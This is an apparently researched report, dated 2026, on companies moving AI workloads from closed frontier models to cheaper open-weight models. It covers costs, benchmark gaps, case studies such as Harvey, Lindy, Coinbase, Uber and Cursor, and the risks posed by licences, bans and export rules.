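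These experiments used short questions with one right answer. For agents, changing models halfway through a job is expensive because the new model can't use the old one's cache and has to process the whole conversation again. Giving the whole failed task to another model, as in the Ergo example, avoids moving a long conversation. Software tests are often a better check than a model's confidence in its own work.

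### Models that fit on one machine

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would take up about 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so its results are of little use for judging what a laptop can do. Chen and colleagues recorded more relevant scores for older, smaller models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a good laptop, scored 70.2% on MMLU, compared with 83.6% for the 70-billion version and 86.4% for GPT-4o. On GPQA, the 8B model scored 31.9% and the 70B model 52.2%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the laptop model was useful for general knowledge but nearly useless for graduate-level science.

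*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of more than 20 models suited to personal machines, using a million real chat and reasoning queries. The models could accurately answer 88.7% of the queries, though accuracy varied by subject. Each query needed only one reply. Long agent sessions are a much harder test because errors build up over dozens of steps, and the gap between open-weight and closed models in Amazon's table is widest there. In the study, the same model delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt on data-centre chips as on personal hardware.

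Models that fit on one larger machine have come closer to small closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip and performed about as well as o4-mini on core reasoning tasks, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025). The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs 16 gigabytes and is comparable to o3-mini. OpenAI had released o4-mini about four months earlier and o3-mini about six months earlier. Both were its cheaper models at the time, so the lag behind its best model was longer. The comparisons appear to be OpenAI's own.

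Accuracy matters even more for a local model than for a hosted one, because hosted tokens are now so cheap that running a model locally saves little. A short answer about a long document costs about a tenth of a cent on GPT-6 Luna. If a wrong answer costs a dollar of someone's time, one extra mistake per thousand answers cancels the saving, even before hardware costs. Some people run small models at home for privacy or offline use, but the savings on tokens alone rarely justify a less accurate model.

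### Harvey's legal tasks

Fine-tuning can narrow the gap on one kind of work. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, compared a Kimi model it had fine-tuned with Claude Opus on 100 legal tasks. The Kimi model fully passed 15% of them for $84, and Opus fully passed 14% for $954. Each passed task therefore cost about a twelfth as much with the Kimi model.

The test provides strong evidence about cost but weak evidence about quality. The two models' success counts differed by one task, but with 100 tasks the true difference in success rates could be about ten percentage points in either direction. The cheaper model saved $8.70 per task. If a failed task takes an hour of a lawyer's time at $300, a success rate three points lower would cancel that saving, and a test of this size can't detect so small a difference. With either model, more than four fifths of the tasks needed further work, although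 a strict pass mark gives no credit for a draft that is mostly right.

On 20 August 2026 Harvey announced Tenet, its first in-house model, built on Kimi K3. 观察者网's *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026) reports Harvey's claim that Tenet outperformed Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the original Kimi K3 on long legal tasks. The most important comparison is with the original Kimi K3, because it suggests that the legal training itself helped. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two closed models, have had newer versions since then.

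Training Tenet took about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. At a retail rent of $4.25 per chip per hour, the chips would cost roughly $930,000, not counting staff, data or failed experiments. If Tenet saves $8.70 per task, Harvey would recover the rent after about 107,000 tasks, or about one for each of the more than 100,000 lawyers it serves. A single law firm would take far longer to recover the rent, and would have to repeat some of the training to benefit from a better base model.

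Harvey has an interest in the test results beyond selling Tenet. 新智元's *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026), a Chinese technology article, notes that owning a capable model gives Harvey more leverage when it negotiates prices with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models it still buys. A convincing score against those models helps in the negotiations even if Harvey keeps using them for its hardest work.

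## Reports from organisations that switched or stayed

In June 2026 Lindy, a San Francisco AI start-up with 25 employees, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek V4. Its monthly API bill had grown larger than its payroll, according to *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Lindy says that its inference costs fell by about 95%, saving millions of dollars a year, and that the success rate stayed the same while replies became slightly slower.

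The saving is believable, since Fortune (2026) listed DeepSeek V4 at $0.87 per million output tokens in July, when Claude Opus 5 cost $25. The evidence on quality is weaker. In a post quoted by Tunguz, the chief executive claimed better performance on many core uses, but the post went out on the day of the switch, so it can't reflect much experience with customers. Lindy pays a third-party host, Atlas Cloud, instead of running its own machines, and DeepSeek earns nothing from the arrangement.

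### Coinbase

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase is a larger and less clear-cut case. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, says AI spending halved while token use kept rising, according to The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*. But in another statement, quoted by Tunguz, Coinbase said only that routing prompts to cheaper models had kept costs "roughly flat" in some cases.

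Accounts of Coinbase's switch also differ. 凤凰网 reports that Coinbase made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default for all its engineers and runs the models on its own servers. EconDash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low* quotes the CEO, Armstrong, as saying that Coinbase was "experimenting with defaulting to" these models through its gateway. A gateway can pass requests to any host, so his statement doesn't show that Coinbase runs the models itself.

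Open-weight models were only one of his five measures. With better caching, Coinbase read 60% of its input from the cache, up from 5%. If cache reads cost a tenth of the normal input price, that change alone cuts the average input price by 52%, ignoring cache-write charges. Coinbase might have saved a large part of the money without leaving Claude or GPT.

### Cost controls at Uber

Uber has published the most detailed account of any company here, and most of its savings came from using fewer or cheaper tokens on models it already had. It had encouraged engineers to use AI coding tools as much as possible, ranked them on leaderboards, and used up its 2026 AI budget within months. By June it had limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). At June prices, $1,500 would have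 bought about 300 Claude Opus sessions like the example agent session in the price lists, so the limit probably affected only heavy users.

Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, reports that Uber's weekly agent requests grew 9.4-fold between February and August, while total AI spending roughly levelled off after April. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell 34% from its peak and the cost per session fell 52%, so switching to open-weight models can't explain either fall.

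The savings came from many small changes:

- Uber extended cache storage from five minutes to an hour for people, who often leave a session idle, but kept five minutes for automated helpers.
- It set reasoning to medium by default and shortened conversations automatically at 400,000 tokens.
- It gave the simpler parts of a job to a cheaper model, while the main model planned and checked the work.
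- It stopped loading the descriptions of every tool at the start of each session. With more than 100 tools installed, these took up 50,000 to 70,000 tokens.

On Opus 5.5, storing 60,000 tokens of tool descriptions and rereading them on every call would add about $0.89 to the $3.00 example session. Uber also lets its agents run database queries inside a short program that returns only a summary. This cut one query on a wide table from 1.4 million tokens to 900.

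*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Axios, 2026) reports that Uber tests open-weight models alongside frontier models on its own past code changes, and that its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, listed experiments with them among the reasons for its lower AI bills. Uber hasn't said how much it uses them.

Neppalli Naga also said that costs fell "not because we've restricted access" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*), which seems inconsistent with the $1,500 limit. Cheaper requests do not prove that the work was worth paying for. In May, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said the company could not yet link its AI use to more useful features for customers.

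Amazon and Meta scrapped their own usage leaderboards at about the same time, in May, according to Roytburg. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a September conference credited both open-weight models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with containing costs.

### Cursor's use of Kimi

Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, released Composer 2 in March 2026, and within hours a developer noticed that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor confirmed this and said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The next version kept the same base, and Cursor put its own share of the computing at 85%. If both figures are comparable, Cursor nearly doubled the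 computing it used for its own training between the two versions.

Composer 2.5 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and it matched GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30. These are the prices Cursor's customers paid, and Cursor hasn't reported what it saved by starting from Kimi instead of training a model from scratch. It ran the underlying model on Fireworks, a hosting provider, according to 凤凰网.

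Cursor probably chose a Chinese base model because it was newer than the American alternatives. Tunguz calculated in March that the leading American open-weight models were eight months old on average, while the Chinese ones were seven weeks old.

Cursor used Kimi, an open-weight model, to start quickly, and left it once it had enough computing power to train its own model. SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, bought Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) promised stronger models that would also be cheaper to run. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, Cursor trained its next model from scratch rather than building on an open-weight one.

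The purchase also showed that companies relying on closed models risk losing access to them, which cannot happen with a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.5. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would cut off the tool's access to its models on 12 November. It later extended the deadline without naming a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

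### Microsoft's cancelled subscriptions

Microsoft moved from one paid coding tool to another, though people sometimes cite it as a company that gave up on expensive frontier models. In May 2026 The Verge reported that Microsoft was cancelling most of its internal licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI, a similar tool that Microsoft owns. Thousands of developers had been using Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*.

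Microsoft's official reason for pulling back from Claude Code was to settle on one tool, but The Decoder also cites sources who said that saving money before the end of the financial year was a major reason. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s quiet Claude Code retreat and the real cost of enterprise AI* notes that engineers kept access to Claude models inside Copilot, so Microsoft presumably still pays Anthropic for some of their tokens. Microsoft has published no figure for the saving. The case is evidence of budget pressure but does not show a move to open-weight models.

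### Companies that moved some work, or none

The table adds six more companies. The details for AT&T and Tinder come from 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. DoorDash's come from Fortune, and the others come from Kulp's interviews in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026).

| Company | Work moved to open-weight models | Reasons given |
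|---|---|---|
| AT&T | About 40% of AI workloads, with a target of 70% within a year | Cost, at 45 billion tokens a day |
| Tinder | Some requests from ordinary users | Expected annual bill rose from $1 million in January to $10 million in July |
| DoorDash | "Lower-level work", to Kimi K2.6 | – |
| SmartBear (software testing) | None yet, but running a large trial | Cost, speed, and fear that an AI developer will launch a rival product |
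| Tanium (security software) | None yet, but testing Thinking Machines' Inkling | Equal to closed models on some tasks, but customers may object to Chinese models |
| Smartsheet (work management) | None; uses mostly Anthropic and Amazon models | Sees open-weight models as a hedge against changes in token prices |

At AT&T's volume, a price difference of 10 cents per million tokens is worth about $1.6 million a year, which easily pays for testing a new model. Companies that give a reason for switching usually switched after their bill had exceeded its budget or become very large. They moved routine work to cheaper models and kept the hardest tasks on frontier models, except for Lindy, which moved everything.

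### Missing failures

These cases show that a 25-person company can run its whole product on a hosted open-weight model, and that a large company can hold its bill steady while its usage multiplies. They can't show how often such attempts succeed, because companies choose which results to announce.

Firms have less reason to announce a failed migration than a successful one, so public reports can overstate how often switching works. Suppose 100 firms try an open-weight model, 30 succeed and 70 go back. If 15 of the successful firms and two of the others discuss it publicly, the success rate among public reports is 88%, while the actual rate is 30%.

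None of the companies above has reported going back to a closed model after switching, but usage records suggest that people often stop using a model without announcing it. On OpenRouter, fewer than one in twenty accounts that tried an open-weight model were still using it in the twelfth week. The share was about the same for closed models, and some of the accounts that stopped may have moved to a different open-weight model.

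Confirmed cases of self-hosting are rare too. The closest is SkillsFuture Singapore, a public agency that uses a language model to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. Lu and colleagues report that the model and the data both stay in a controlled environment and that the work goes 62.5 times faster than before. However, the agency bought the model instead of downloading open weights, so the case supports keeping data in-house but not switching to open-weight models.

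### What matters besides price

The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, asked companies in 2024 why they had moved to a new model. The companies cited security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%), as quoted by Willison (2024). Most of these moves were probably between closed models, so the answers are better evidence of why firms change supplier than of why they choose open weights.

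Data protection is the reason executives and researchers mention most for using open models. Iz Beltagy of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that heavily regulated industries such as finance and healthcare are among the most interested in open models because they need to keep data on their own systems. Firms also want assurance that a developer won't train competing products on their data, according to Fortune (2026).

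A third-party host solves only the second problem. Lindy's data now goes to Atlas Cloud instead of Anthropic. The first problem can also be addressed without open weights. As Lu and colleagues note, a private copy of a closed model can sometimes run in a government-approved cloud. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with two European companies, Mistral and SAP, to run AI for public administration in European data centres under a board of European nationals.

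Unlike an ordinary API, a private copy also protects buyers from unexpected changes to the model. Holding the weights protects them better, because they can keep using the same version for as long as the hardware lasts.

Speed is a weaker reason to switch. SmartBear hopes that open-weight models will reply faster, but Lindy's replies became slower. None of the companies above mentions offline use, probably because their products need a network connection.

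Despite these advantages, a firm that uses an open-weight model takes on work that a closed model's developer would otherwise do. Harman Kaur, Tanium's technology chief, told Kulp that a firm has to choose a model, decide where to run it and pick the first uses. It then has to test the model, possibly fine-tune it, and check that its files come from a trustworthy source and contain no malicious code.

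Medisetty thanks a core team of 32 people for Uber's efficiency work, which gives an idea of the staff needed to do this well. If each spent three months on it and cost $200,000 a year, the bill would be $1.6 million, which is reasonable for Uber but too expensive for most firms.

Staying with a provider is much easier than switching, and most teams stay. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, reported by BigDATAwire, 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. Upgrading also became a good way to save money in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing better models at lower prices.

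### Licences that charge the hosts

A firm that relies on competition between hosts also depends on a licence that allows it, and Moonshot has tightened its terms. Kimi K2's licence only required commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, according to Willison (2026). Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering K3.

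Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot is seeking a share of revenue from large American clouds and has reportedly signed such deals with smaller ones, according to Outlook Business. A host that pays a share to the developer can't cut its price as far, which may help explain why most hosts charged the same as Moonshot when K3 came out.

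The restriction doesn't apply to a firm that runs K3 only for its own staff, but analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run such a large model themselves. So most firms that can use the weights freely can't afford the machines to run them, and the hosts that own such machines have to negotiate.

### Bans on Chinese models

Most bans so far have targeted services that may send data to China. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. That May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate committee that Microsoft employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app. Microsoft's cloud nevertheless offered DeepSeek's R1 model. Running the weights on machines outside China removes the worry about where the data goes.

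Some objections to Chinese open-weight models remain. Kaur told Kulp that they "tend to perform better" but that she wasn't sure Tanium should offer them to customers. Fitz Nowlan of SmartBear accepts that a model may carry political bias from its makers, but doubts that this affects technical work such as choosing which tool to call. If a firm's customers ask where its models come from, a lost contract could easily cost the firm more than it saves on tokens.

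A US ban on the weights themselves would do far more damage. In Menlo's 2026 survey of nearly 400 AI leaders at American companies, reported by 凤凰网, 89% of spending on open models went to Chinese ones, and 61% went to Kimi alone. Open models accounted for only 4% of all model spending, so a ban would barely affect the economy as a whole, but companies like Lindy would have to move everything again. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's attempt to earn money from K3 creates new risks of a ban. One possible reason is that a government can block payments and contracts between American clouds and a Chinese company far more easily than a download.

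### Slower releases and closed weights

Export rules can limit the supply of future models even if nobody bans the current ones. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

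The delay would matter because Chinese open-weight models already trail the best American ones. An outside estimate reported by 凤凰网 puts the lag at about six to nine months, while Amazon's test results suggest ten weeks to six months. If a model is six months behind at release and its successor comes out six months later, a buyer who stays with that developer is never more than about a year behind. If the successor takes a year, the lag reaches 18 months. The buyer could switch to another developer's weights, but other Chinese developers may face the same chip shortage.

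Developers could also stop publishing weights, and they have financial reasons to do so. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had a net loss of 2.07 billion yuan on revenue of 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026. 凤凰网 also reports a fierce debate inside Alibaba over how much to spend on open models. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, settled it by arguing that Qwen's users pay for the company's cloud. That argument holds only while the cloud earns enough from them. If a developer stopped publishing, the weights that buyers already had would fall further behind newer models each month.

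New models from outside China reduce these risks. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private but published those of Muse Glimmer in August, according to Kulp. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling in July, and Amazon released Ergo in December. In Europe, the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Switzerland has Apertus, a smaller public model.

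A firm that can't use Chinese models therefore has more choice than in March, when Cursor picked Kimi. It may still have to accept a weaker model for some work, since Ergo scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on most public tests. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for Inkling, so the alternatives aren't fully independent of Chinese models.
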